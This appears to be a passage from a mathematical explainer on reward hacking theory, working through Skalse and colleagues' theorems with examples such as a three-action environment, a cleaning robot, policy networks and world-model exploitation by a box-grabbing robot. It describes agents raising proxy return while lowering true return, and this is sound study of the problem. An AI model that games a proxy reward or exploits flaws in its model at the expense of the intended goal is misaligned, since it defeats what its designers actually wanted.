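| 0, 1, 1 | any mixture of b and c | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2.9 | always c | 3 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0.9 | always b | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows why a small loss is not necessarily reassuring. Under that proxy, if ε is small enough, every ε-suboptimal policy takes b almost all the time, so its true return is about 1, although 3 is possible. The harm comes from aiming for high proxy return, and comparing two policies inside the set does not reveal it.

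Corollary 2 also holds if "ε-suboptimal" refers to the true return, since the proof works for any reward function. The true returns of all policies in the set are then within ε of each other, so hacking can lower the true return by at most ε. However, a designer who could restrict training to this set would have little need for a proxy.

### Nearly deterministic policies

The other restriction removes policies that are very random. Skalse and colleagues call a policy δ-deterministic if, in every state, it takes some action with probability at least δ. They had in mind learning algorithms that nearly always take one preferred action but occasionally explore. The second half of Corollary 2 is the same result for these policies. For every δ below 1, any two rewards that are non-trivial and unhackable on the set of δ-deterministic policies are equivalent on it.

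The printed proof contains a slip in the range it gives for the exploration rate η (written ε in the paper). The proof changes a deterministic policy so that, in each state, the agent follows the original policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. It then requires η to lie between δ and 1, but η has to be small. With three actions, δ = 0.9 and η = 0.95, for example, the preferred action would have a probability of only 0.05 + 0.95/3, or about 0.37, so the changed policy would not be in the set.

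Setting η = 1 − δ repairs the proof. The preferred action then has probability δ + (1 − δ)/|A|, and every other action has probability (1 − δ)/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. If each probability changes by less than (1 − δ)/|A|, the preferred action's probability stays above δ and the others stay above 0. An open ball of radius (1 − δ)/|A| around this policy therefore lies inside the set. With three actions and δ = 0.9, the radius is about 0.033.

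In the three-action example, "c with probability 0.99, otherwise a" and "always b" are both 0.99-deterministic, and moving from the first to the second lowers the true return from 2.97 to 1. But the two policies are far apart. When δ is above 1/2, the set has a separate piece around each deterministic policy, and a method that changes the policy gradually can't move between pieces without leaving the set.

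Each piece contains an open set, so each has hacking pairs, but the losses in true return within a piece are smaller. In the piece around "always c" with δ = 0.9, changing the probabilities of a, b and c from (0.05, 0, 0.95) to (0, 0.1, 0.9) raises the proxy return from 0.95 to 1 and lowers the true return from 2.85 to 2.8. A hack that lowers the probability of c by d has to raise the probability of b by more than d, so the true return falls by less than 2d. Within this piece d is at most 0.1, so the loss is less than 0.2.

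Imposing both restrictions at once doesn't rule out hacking either, because policies close enough to a deterministic optimal policy are both nearly optimal and nearly deterministic, and they include an open set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends Corollary 2, for the same two policy sets, to errors in the transition probabilities.

### Policies close to a given policy

A designer who already has an acceptable policy might allow only small changes to it. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Joar Skalse's AI Alignment Forum summary of the paper, includes policies "sufficiently close to a given base policy" among those the theorem covers, though Corollary 2 doesn't mention this restriction.

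If the given policy is fully random, a small enough ball around it is an open set of allowed policies. If it never takes some action, mixing in a little of the uniform policy gives a fully random policy still inside the original ball, and a smaller ball around that policy is an open set of allowed policies.

In the three-action example, making the earlier shift away from the uniform policy five times larger gives the policy (0.283, 0.433, 0.283). This policy has a higher proxy return than the uniform policy (0.717 compared with 0.667) and a lower true return (1.283 compared with 1.333), and no action's probability differs by more than 0.1 between the two.

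This restriction limits the damage, unlike the restriction to nearly optimal policies. If no probability may move by more than r, a hack that starts from the uniform policy moves at most r of the probability away from c and so loses less than 2r. In a general environment with rewards between 0 and 1, moving a fraction r of the probability in every state changes the return by at most r/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 this bound is 10,000r, which is useful only when r is below 0.01, since returns can't differ by more than 100. A later section covers limits on the KL divergence from a reference policy, which measures closeness differently.

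The ball around a starting policy can contain a hacking pair even if the starting policy belongs to none. For example, "always c" is best under both rewards, so no change to it can raise the proxy return, but the ball around it contains the hacking pair from (0.05, 0, 0.95) to (0, 0.1, 0.9). The previous section showed that a fully random starting policy does belong to a hacking pair unless the rewards are equivalent or one is trivial.

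### Infinite sets without volume

Skalse and colleagues informally describe Theorem 1 as covering any policy set with "volume". This description also holds for some sets that the theorem doesn't cover because they contain no open set. One example is the set of policies whose action probabilities are all irrational. It has the full volume of the policy space, but every open set also contains policies with rational probabilities. The set still includes a hacking pair for any two non-trivial, non-equivalent rewards. By a theorem of Steinhaus, the differences between points in a set with positive volume include every sufficiently small vector. In the space of visit counts, one of these vectors raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

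Positive volume is sufficient for this conclusion but not necessary. The set of policies with rational probabilities has zero volume, yet it contains policies arbitrarily close to any given policy. A hacking pair satisfies two strict inequalities, and returns vary continuously with the policy, so rounding the pair's probabilities to close enough rational values gives another hacking pair.

For thinner sets, hackability depends on the set's shape. The simplest case is a set whose visit counts all lie on one straight line, such as the mixtures of two actions in a single-step environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of rewards is hackable on such a set. Return is linear in the visit counts, so under a non-trivial reward it rises steadily in one direction along the line. Two non-trivial rewards that are not equivalent must therefore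 rank the policies in opposite orders.

The level-set proof of Theorem 1 extends this to higher dimensions, although Skalse and colleagues don't state the extension. If the visit counts of the policies in the set fill some open region of the smallest flat space that contains them all, the proof works unchanged inside that space. Forbidding an action in some state gives such a set. It has no volume among all policies, but it is the full policy set of a smaller environment, so the theorem applies there. In the three-action example, forbidding action a makes the proxy trivial, and forbidding either b or c makes it equivalent to the true reward.

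Sets that don't fill a region of their flat space may or may not be hackable. Skalse and colleagues give one example of each, using three policies A, B and C. The true reward ranks A above B and B above C, while the proxy ties B with C and ranks A above both. The first set contains A and all mixtures of B and C, and on this set the proxy is a simplification of the true reward. The second set is meant to be hackable, but the paper gives the same formula for it as for the first, a misprint that also appears in the conference version.

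The accompanying figure shows that the second set is meant to contain B and all mixtures of A and C. Its caption describes a hacking pair, X and Y, in which Y has the same return under both rewards. The figure keeps the returns of A and B fixed and raises that of C, so Y must be B, and X must be a mixture of A and C whose proxy return has risen above B's.

The three-action example has the same structure, except that its proxy ties the two best actions instead of the two worst.

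| Policy set | Proxy returns | True returns | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| always a, and all mixtures of b and c | 0 for a, 1 for every mixture | 0 for a, 1 to 3 for the mixtures | no |
| always b, and all mixtures of a and c | 1 for b, p for c with probability p | 1 for b, 3p for c with probability p | yes |
| always c, and all mixtures of a and b | 1 for c, p for b with probability p | 3 for c, p for b with probability p | no |

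In the middle row, any mixture with p strictly between 1/3 and 1 forms a hacking pair with "always b", because its proxy return is below 1 and its true return is above 1. In the top row, proxy returns differ only between the mixtures and "always a". The mixtures have both the higher proxy return and the higher true return, so the row contains no hacking pair.

Adding a policy to a set can therefore create an interesting unhackable pair. On the mixtures of b and c alone, the proxy is trivial. After "always a" is added, the proxy is non-trivial, still unhackable, and not equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their account of infinite sets is incomplete, and there is no general test for which infinite sets allow such pairs.

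### Policy networks

Whether a trained policy comes from a set with volume depends on how the policy is represented. The simplest representation is a softmax table, which stores a separate score for every action in every state and makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (2022) notes that such tables cover the interior of the policy space, and that small changes to the scores can move the policy in every possible direction. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) points out that a softmax table attains a deterministic optimal policy only as the scores go to infinity. A softmax table therefore represents exactly the fully random policies, and Theorem 1 applies.

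Tables don't generalise to states the agent has never seen. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives this as one reason to use parametrised functions instead, often neural networks. A network computes the scores for all states from one shared list of parameters. If it has k parameters and k is less than |S|(|A| − 1), the number of free action probabilities, the set of policies it can represent has zero volume. A smooth function of k numbers can't fill an open region of a space with more than k dimensions.

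Even large networks usually have fewer parameters than there are states. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the state is the text so far, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ states of exactly three tokens. That is more than 100 times the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter model. Theorem 1 therefore does not apply to the set of policies that such a model can represent. The model may be unable to make the small harmful changes that exist near every fully random policy.

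Two hypothetical networks for the three-action example each have a single parameter θ and apply the softmax function to their scores for a, b and c. The first network's scores are 0, θ and 2θ, and the second's are 0, 2θ and θ.

| θ | Proxy return of either network | True return of the first | True return of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.814 | 1.827 | 1.428 |
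| 1 | 0.910 | 2.240 | 1.399 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 2.898 | 1.092 |

In the first network, increasing θ shifts probability towards the actions with higher scores, and neither reward ever falls as the score rises. Both returns therefore increase with θ, and the proxy is equivalent to the true reward on this set of policies. The second network has the same proxy return at every value of θ, but its true return peaks at about 1.43 near θ = 0.6 and then falls towards 1. Raising θ from 1 to 3 is therefore a hack in the second network, but a designer who sees only the proxy return can't tell it from the first.

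*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* plots returns for another one-parameter family of policies, in which θ is the probability of taking the first of two actions in each of three states. The paper compares returns under different transition probabilities, but plots for different rewards can be read the same way. Where one return rises with θ and the other falls, the two returns rank policies with nearby values of θ in opposite orders. This happens for θ up to about 0.3 in one of the paper's examples and for all θ in another.

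With two or more parameters, a similar test uses gradients. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the true and proxy returns with respect to the network's parameters, and suppose they are linearly independent at some setting of the parameters. Let u₁ and u₂ be the unit vectors in the directions of g₁ and g₂. Because u₁ · u₂ is below 1, changing the parameters in the direction u₂ − u₁ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. A small enough step gives a hacking pair of policies, both of which the network can represent. This is an inference from the local lemma in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which the paper proves for open sets of policies, not for network parameters. The lemma's first-order argument carries over if the parameters can vary freely and the returns are differentiable.

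A network has a hacking pair if the two gradients are independent at even one parameter setting. Training may end at a maximum of the proxy return, where g₂ is zero and the test is inconclusive, but the network still has a hacking pair if the gradients are independent at some other setting. It would be surprising if the gradients were dependent at every setting when the network has many parameters and the proxy differs from the true reward in a complicated way, but this is a judgement about typical networks that the argument doesn't prove.

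Hacking can also occur when the gradients of the two returns are aligned. For example, a one-parameter family of policies might run in a straight line from (0.1, 0, 0.9) to "always c", and then in another straight line to (0.05, 0.5, 0.45). Both returns rise along the first line and fall along the second. But going from the start of the path to the end raises the proxy return from 0.9 to 0.95 and lowers the true return from 2.7 to 1.85. This can't happen on the set of all fully random policies, because the policies with any given true return form a connected set there, whereas on a path they can be two separate points.

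The gradient test also helps with agents that can't observe the whole state. *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* points out that any parametrised family of policies based on observations is also a family of policies based on states. Theorem 1 did not settle the case of the parcel robot that has no record of whether it has entered the bedroom. Suppose this robot goes through the bedroom with probability x and through the hall otherwise. At the door, it delivers the parcel with probability y, whichever route it took.

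Suppose the true reward is 1 for a delivery through the hall and 0 otherwise, while the proxy reward is 1 for any delivery. If we leave out the discount, which affects both returns equally, the true return is (1 − x)y and the proxy return is y. Their gradients with respect to x and y are (−y, 1 − x) and (0, 1), which are linearly independent whenever y is positive, so hacking pairs exist. For example, if x goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and y from 0.8 to 0.9, the proxy return rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and the true return falls from 0.64 to 0.45.

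## Deterministic policies and other finite sets

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| such policies. This set is finite, so Theorem 1 does not apply, and unhackable proxies that are neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward generally exist. The usefulness of such a proxy depends on how many policies the set contains and how close their returns are.

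### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues introduce finite sets with the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A deterministic policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight deterministic policies. A reward function assigns a non-negative number to each room, and the return is the sum of the numbers for the rooms cleaned. For example, under the reward function (1, 2, 3), cleaning the attic and the kitchen gives a return of 1 + 3 = 4. The table gives the return of every policy under five reward functions.

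| Rooms cleaned | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1.5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| all three | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

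One way to simplify a reward is to omit some of the rooms. Suppose the true reward is (1, 1, 1) and the proxy is (1, 1, 0), which omits the kitchen. To raise the proxy return, the robot must clean more of the attic and bedroom, which adds at least 1 to the true return. Neglecting the kitchen subtracts at most 1, so the true return never falls and the proxy is unhackable. The proxy (1, 0, 0) omits two rooms and is hackable. Switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy return from 0 to 1 and lowers the true return from 2 to 1.

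Another way is to ignore differences between rooms. Suppose the proxy is (1, 1, 1) and the true reward is (1, 1.5, 2). Any two rooms are worth at least 2.5 and no single room is worth more than 2, so cleaning more rooms is always better and the proxy is unhackable. If the true reward is (1, 1.5, 3) instead, switching from the kitchen alone to the attic and bedroom raises the proxy return from 1 to 2 but lowers the true return from 3 to 2.5. The proxy (1, 1, 1) is unhackable exactly when the most valuable room is worth no more than the other two combined.

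Skalse and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that omitting details is fine if together they matter less than any single detail the proxy includes. The rule fits the examples above, but a proxy can satisfy it and still be hackable. Let the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen be (1, 1.5, 0.8) and the proxy rewards be (1, 1.5, 0). The only omitted room, the kitchen, is worth less than either of the others, so the proxy satisfies the rule. But switching from the attic and kitchen to the bedroom alone raises the proxy return from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the true return from 1.8 to 1.5.

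The test depends on the smallest gap between two different proxy returns, which is 0.5 here. If the omitted rooms are together worth no more than this gap, neglecting them can't outweigh a rise in the proxy return. If they are worth more, we get a hacking pair by taking two policies separated by the smallest gap and adding all the omitted rooms to the one with the lower proxy return. Finding the smallest gap means comparing every combination of the included rooms, so this condition saves little work. Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for either kind of simplification and concluded that one has to check the sets of rooms against each other. The number of pairs of policies grows from 28 for three rooms to about 550 billion for 20.

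Both unhackable proxies become hackable if the robot can randomise. For the proxy that ignores differences, a policy that cleans the kitchen with probability 0.9 and otherwise does nothing has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.8. Switching to "always the attic" raises the proxy return to 1 but lowers the true return to 1. For the proxy that omits the kitchen, the returns before and after the switch are the same if the robot starts with a policy that cleans the bedroom and kitchen with probability 0.9.

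### Unhackable proxies on finite sets

Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues generalises the cleaning robot example to any environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a corrected form of the theorem, which covers every finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one straight line. On such a set, every true reward has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward.

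If the true reward is trivial, any non-trivial proxy will do. Otherwise, the true reward R can be changed gradually into −R, which reverses every strict preference. Returns are linear in the reward, so they change continuously along the way, and two policies must tie before they can swap places. Because the set has finitely many pairs of policies, there is a first point at which some strict preference of R becomes a tie. The reward at that point can serve as the proxy. It is unhackable because it has not reversed any of R's strict preferences, and it is not equivalent to R because it ties two policies that R ranks differently.

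The proxy must also be non-trivial, which is guaranteed if the route from R to −R avoids every trivial reward. The straight route does not, because it passes through the zero reward. A reward is trivial on the set if its dot product with the difference between any two policies' visit counts is zero. If the visit counts do not all lie on one line, at least two of these differences point in independent directions. The trivial rewards then satisfy at least two independent linear equations, so they form a subspace with at least two dimensions fewer than the space of all rewards. Such a subspace can't separate R from −R, just as a wire stretched across a room can't divide the room in two, so some route between them avoids every trivial reward.

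In the three-action example, the true reward for a, b and c is (0, 1, 3). One route lowers the reward for c from 3 to −3 and then the reward for b from 1 to −1. The first tie comes when the reward for c reaches 1, which gives (0, 1, 1), the proxy used in the earlier sections. If the route lowers the reward for b before the reward for c, the first tie is at (0, 0, 3), a proxy under which a and b are equally bad. Both proxies are simplifications of the true reward on the three deterministic policies. The first tie on a route cannot be between a and c alone, because the reward for b starts between theirs.

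These two proxies are also unhackable with each other, although neither is a simplification of the other. In fact, any two simplifications of the same reward are unhackable with each other. A simplification never breaks a tie or reverses a preference, so if the first ranks π′ strictly above π, the original reward does too, and the second either ranks π′ above π or ties them. A designer could therefore switch between two simplifications of the true reward, and no change of policy that improves one would lower the other.

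The proof needs a finite set because an infinite set may have no first tie. If the true returns of different policies can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, some preferences may reverse as soon as the reward begins to change.

The original version of Theorem 2 required only two policies with different visit counts. Its proof correctly defines a trivial reward as one that gives every policy the same return c, but then treats c as fixed when counting dimensions. Since c can be any number, the trivial rewards have one more dimension than the proof allows. With two policies, the trivial rewards satisfy a single equation, so they form a hyperplane that every continuous path from R to −R must cross.

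A set of two policies is also the simplest counterexample to the original statement. Suppose the true reward ranks the first policy above the second. Every proxy then either ranks them the same way and is equivalent, reverses the ranking and is hackable, or ties them and is trivial. As the previous section explained, the same holds for any larger set whose visit counts lie on one line.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes the missing condition as a minor oversight, and the omission hardly matters for deterministic policies. Their visit counts are the corners of a convex solid, and no three corners lie on one line. The set of all deterministic policies therefore fails the condition only in an environment with one state and two actions.

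Two-policy sets are useful for comparing a proxy-optimal policy with a reference policy, as in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. The paper's method corrects a designer's proxy over several rounds. In its basic form, people compare the behaviour of the two policies in each round, and the method adjusts the proxy to fit their answers, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high. The proxy-optimal policy's proxy return is always at least as high as the reference policy's. So unless their proxy returns are equal, the proxy is hackable on the set of these two policies exactly when the reference policy has the higher true return.

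Theorem 2 concerns errors in the reward only. The corresponding guarantee fails for errors in the transition probabilities, as a later section explains.

### When a simplification exists

The proxy that Theorem 2 supplies may break ties in the true reward. A designer who considers the tied policies interchangeable may prefer a simplification, which keeps every tie. Theorem 3 of Skalse and colleagues gives a test for whether a non-trivial simplification exists on a finite set:

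1. Group the policies by true return, so that each group contains policies that tie.
2. In each group, pick one policy and subtract its visit counts from those of the others.
3. Count the independent directions among all these differences, taking the groups together. Call this number k.
4. Find the dimension d of the smallest flat space that contains the visit counts of the whole set.

A non-trivial simplification exists if and only if k ≤ d − 2. The definition of d here differs from the one in the printed theorem, for reasons given below.

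The test counts the dimensions left for rewards that keep every tie. If we treat two rewards as the same when their returns on the set differ only by a constant, the rewards form a d-dimensional space. A reward that keeps every tie cannot change along any of the k directions, which leaves d − k dimensions. If the true reward R is non-trivial, R and its multiples take up one of them.

If d − k is 1, the only rewards that keep the ties are multiples of R. Positive multiples are equivalent to R, negative multiples reverse its ordering of the policies, and zero is trivial, so none is a non-trivial simplification. If d − k is at least 2, a path from R to −R can keep every tie and avoid the trivial reward. The reward at which the first new tie appears along this path is a non-trivial simplification.

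For the cleaning robot, the test's answer depends on the true reward. Returns depend only on which rooms the robot cleans, so three zeros or ones can replace a policy's visit counts, and d is 3. Under the true reward (1, 1, 1), the three one-room policies tie, and so do the three two-room policies. In the first group, swapping the attic for the bedroom gives one direction and swapping the bedroom for the kitchen gives another. The second group contains the same swaps, so it adds no new direction and k is 2. Since 2 is greater than d − 2 = 1, there is no non-trivial simplification. Any per-room proxy that keeps the ties must give every room the same reward. The unhackable proxy (1, 1, 0) is not a simplification, because it gives the attic a higher reward than the kitchen. Under the true reward (1, 1.5, 2), no two policies tie, so k is 0 and a simplification exists, such as the proxy (1, 1,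 1).

The answer also depends on which proxies the designer can express. If the designer could set a separate reward for each of the eight outcomes, the eight policies would have independent visit counts, so d would be 7. The swaps in the two groups would no longer coincide, and k would be 4, which is less than d − 2 = 5. One simplification of (1, 1, 1) gives a reward of 0 for no rooms, 1 for one room, and 2 for two or three rooms.

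When each room has its own reward, it is hard to give two chosen policies equal value without also tying others. Skalse and colleagues imagine an owner who doesn't care about the attic as long as the robot cleans the bedroom and kitchen. A per-room proxy can tie "all three" with "bedroom and kitchen" only by giving the attic a reward of 0, so cleaning the attic adds nothing even when the robot cleans no other room. Skalse and colleagues picture the eight policies as the corners of a cube, which this proxy flattens into a square.

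Groups can overlap in the same way in larger environments. In Skalse and colleagues' example, an agent can take several equally rewarded routes around an obstacle and then choose a task. The policies for each task form their own group of ties, but the choice of route changes the visit counts in the same way in each group, so it counts only once towards k. A simplification is hardest to find when there are many ties of different kinds.

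The printed theorem defines dimension as the number of linearly independent vectors in a set, and with that definition the test can give wrong answers. In the three-action example, the visit counts of the three deterministic policies are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are linearly independent, so the printed dimension is 3. If the true reward is (0, 1, 1), "always b" and "always c" tie, so k is 1. Since 1 ≤ 3 − 2, the printed test predicts a non-trivial simplification. None exists, because a simplification would have to keep this tie and add another, which would make all three policies tie. The three points lie in a plane, so d is 2. The corrected test requires 1 ≤ 0, which is false, so it correctly predicts no non-trivial simplification.

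The error extends beyond this example. When the discount factor γ is below 1, visit counts sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the flat space that contains them does not contain the origin. The number of linearly independent vectors is then d + 1, and the printed condition becomes k ≤ d − 1. Every non-trivial reward satisfies this condition, because d − k is always at least 1. Taken literally, the theorem would imply that every non-trivial reward has a non-trivial simplification, but Skalse and colleagues state that some have none. Their proof describes a reward by one number per dimension plus a constant, which is correct when the dimension is that of the flat space, so the theorem holds once the definition is changed to match.

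Corollary 3 states that a non-trivial simplification exists whenever a finite set has at least two policies and no two of them have the same true return. This fails for a set of exactly two policies, because the only available tie makes the proxy trivial. The corollary holds if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line, since k is then 0 and d is at least 2.

### Which rankings a reward can produce

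A designer may want a proxy that ties two particular policies and keeps the rest in order. Reward functions can't produce every ranking, so this proxy may not exist even when the theorems guarantee that some unhackable proxy does. Skalse and colleagues used a computer to find all the rankings that reward functions can produce in an environment with two states and two actions, both numbered 0 and 1. Each action moves the agent to the state with the same number. The agent starts in either state with probability 1/2, and the discount factor is 0.5.

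There are four deterministic policies: always move to 0, always move to 1, stay in the current state, and switch at every step. Their visit counts are as follows.

| Policy | In 0, move to 0 | In 0, move to 1 | In 1, move to 0 | In 1, move to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows add up to 1.5 times the third row plus 0.5 times the fourth. The returns therefore satisfy the same equation under every reward function:

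J(to 0) + J(to 1) = 1.5 J(stay) + 0.5 J(switch).

Four policies have 24 strict orderings. If "to 0" and "to 1" both rank above the other two policies, the left side of the equation exceeds the right, and if both rank below, the left side is less than the right. This rules out eight orderings. The equation also rules out the ordering with "to 0" first, "switch" second, "to 1" third and "stay" last. In that ordering, J(to 0) + J(to 1) exceeds J(switch) + J(stay), but the right side of the equation is less than J(switch) + J(stay) because it gives more weight to J(stay), the lower of the two. Three similar orderings fail for the same reason. That leaves twelve, the same number that Skalse and colleagues found.

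A much older theorem, from Cover's *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (1967), gives the same count. Cover asked how many ways an art judge can rank n paintings by taking weighted averages of d numerical attributes. Here the policies are the paintings, their visit counts are the attributes, and the reward function supplies the weights. The equation above confines the four policies to a plane, and no three of them lie on one line. Cover proved that four such points always have exactly 12 possible orderings. For n such points in a plane, his formula gives n(n − 1) orderings out of n!, so the share that is possible falls quickly as policies are added. All n! orderings are possible once the points are in general position in at least n − 1 dimensions, as the three policies in the three-action example are.

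The positions of the points still determine which orderings are possible. In Cover's example of four points, any point can come first if they form the corners of a quadrilateral, but a point inside the triangle formed by the other three can never come first or last. The four policies in the two-state environment form a quadrilateral. Adding the uniform policy to the three deterministic ones in the three-action example puts a point in the middle of a triangle, so no reward makes the uniform policy strictly best.

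Deterministic policies do not have this limitation. Skalse and colleagues note that a deterministic policy is optimal in any environment if the reward is 0 for the actions it takes and −1 for all others. A designer can therefore always find a reward that makes one chosen deterministic policy optimal, but is restricted in how that reward ranks the other policies.

For each possible ordering of the policies in the two-state environment, only two of the six pairs can be tied without reversing another preference or making the reward trivial. For example, suppose the true reward ranks the policies, from lowest to highest, as "to 0", "stay", "to 1" and "switch". Skalse and colleagues give a reward that ties the lowest two. The reward is 0 for staying in state 0, 3 for moving from 0 to 1, 2 for moving from 1 to 0, and 1 for staying in state 1. The policies' returns, in the same order, are 1, 1,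 3 and 5. Another reward can tie the highest two.

No non-trivial simplification can give the middle two policies, "stay" and "to 1", the same return. If they had the same return, the equation would put the return of "to 0" exactly halfway between theirs and that of "switch". Since "switch" ranks above "stay", "to 0" would also rank above "stay", which reverses one of the original preferences. A designer who regards "stay" and "to 1" as equally good therefore can't give them equal returns under the proxy without making it hackable or trivial. If any three of the policies tie, the fourth must tie with them.

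Each reward corresponds to a direction in the plane of the visit counts, and it ranks the policies by how far they lie in that direction. Rotating the direction changes the ordering one swap at a time. Each of the 12 orderings covers a wedge of directions, and the wedge's two edges are the ordering's two simplifications. In this example, the proof of Theorem 2 amounts to rotating the direction half a turn, from R to −R, and taking the first edge reached as the proxy.

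Per-room rewards restrict the possible orderings of the cleaning robot's policies even more. Its eight policies have 40,320 strict orderings, but positive per-room rewards can produce only 12 of them. The 12 come from the six ways to rank the rooms by value and, for each ranking, whether the most valuable room is worth more or less than the other two combined.

The wedges shrink as the number of policies grows. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has over a million deterministic policies, but their visit counts lie in a space of only 30 dimensions. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, returns are between 0 and 10, so the average gap between neighbouring returns is less than 0.00001. A very small change to the reward can then reverse the preference between two policies.

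### Policies on a fine grid

We can use the three-action example to calculate how quickly the guarantee weakens. We allow only policies whose action probabilities are multiples of 1/n. For n = 1 these are the three deterministic policies, and larger n gives a finer grid. The true reward stays at (0, 1, 3), and the proxy is (0, x, 3). Shifting and rescaling puts any proxy that rewards c more than a into this form without changing how it ranks policies. For instance, the original proxy (0, 1, 1) is equivalent to (0, 3, 3), so x = 3.

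Suppose a change of policy raises the probability of b by i/n and lowers that of c by k/n. The true return changes by (i − 3k)/n and the proxy return by (xi − 3k)/n. These changes have opposite signs exactly when 3k/i lies strictly between x and 1. Since i can be any whole number from 1 to n and k any whole number from 0 to n, the proxy is unhackable if x lies between the largest value of 3k/i below 1 and the smallest value above 1, inclusive.

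| n | Policies on the grid | Unhackable range of x | Non-trivial simplification exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 to 3 | yes |
| 2 | 6 | 0 to 1.5 | yes |
| 3 | 10 | 0 to 1.5 | no |
| 10 | 66 | 0.9 to 1.125 | no |
| 100 | 5,151 | 0.99 to about 1.01 | no |

With n = 1, the reward for b can be anything from the reward for a to the reward for c, so the designer needs to know only the order of the three actions. With n = 2, the original proxy, (0, 1, 1), is already outside the range. Moving from an even mixture of a and c to "always b" lowers the true return from 1.5 to 1 but raises the proxy return from 0.5 to 1.

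For n = 10, two comparisons set the limits of the range. The policy that takes c with probability 0.3 and a otherwise has a return of 0.9 under both rewards. "Always b" has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of x, so moving from "always b" to this mixture is a hack if x is below 0.9. The policy that takes b with probability 0.8 and a otherwise has a true return of 0.8 and a proxy return of 0.8x, which exceeds 0.9 if x is above 1.125. In that case, moving from the mixture of a and c to this policy is a hack.

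As n grows, simplifications disappear much sooner than unhackable proxies. From n = 3 onwards, the grid contains two policies with the same true return, either "always b" and the policy that takes c with probability 1/3 and a otherwise, or a scaled-down version of this pair. A simplification must keep this tie, which forces x to be 1 and makes the proxy equivalent to the true reward. The test from Theorem 3 gives the same result. All the ties lie along a single direction in a plane, so k is 1, d is 2, and the condition k ≤ d − 2 fails. The unhackable proxies in the last three rows, other than x = 1, all break ties in the true reward.

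For large n, the range is roughly 1 − 1/n to 1 + 1/n. At n = 100, a designer must therefore get the reward for b right to within about 1% to benefit from the guarantee. But the guarantee adds little when the proxy is that accurate. If x is 1.01, a policy's proxy return exceeds its true return by 0.01 times the probability of b, so by at most 0.01. Even on the set of all stochastic policies, where this proxy is hackable, any hack lowers the true return by less than 0.01.

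A realistic set can contain far more policies. Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so a given program can represent only a finite set of policies, and Theorem 2 technically applies to any such set whose visit counts do not lie on one line. With a grid step of 2⁻²⁴, roughly the precision of a standard 32-bit number just below 1, x would have to be within about 0.00000006 of 1.

Skalse took a similar view in a later summary of the paper, where he explained that unhackable proxies exist on a finite set essentially because a small perturbation of the true reward gives an almost identical reward on that set. He thought the result unlikely to help much in practice. The grid calculation supports this view for large sets, but on small sets the perturbation need not be small. With three deterministic policies, x can be as high as 3 when the true value is 1, and the cleaning robot's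 proxy can give the same reward for a room worth 1 as for a room worth 2. However, the designer has to be sure that training will only choose among those few policies, and adding a policy that skips chores one time in ten makes the cleaning proxies hackable.

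## A correct reward with a wrong model of the environment

In the cases so far, the agent had a wrong reward in a known environment. An agent can also have the correct reward but a wrong model of what its actions do. Many agents now train inside a world model, a learned model that predicts the result of each action. For instance, Dreamer 4 trains an agent to play Minecraft inside a video model learned largely from recorded play (*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, 2026).

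*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes errors in a learned model used to train a humanoid robot's policy for grabbing a box. In one simulated run, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the box slid towards a distant hand as if pulled. The researchers ran the policy on the real robot, recorded what happened, and used the recordings to correct the model.

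This failure, called model exploitation, is the main subject of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026), the source of the gradient proof in an earlier section.

### Exploitable models

Fix the reward function, the discount factor and everything else about an MDP except its transition probabilities. Let T be the true transition probabilities and T′ those of the model. Write J₁(π) for the return of a policy π under T and J₂(π) for its return under T′. The two transition models are exploitable on a policy set if the set contains policies π and π′ with

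J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′).

This is the 2022 definition with two transition models in place of two rewards, and "trivial" and "equivalent" carry over in the same way.

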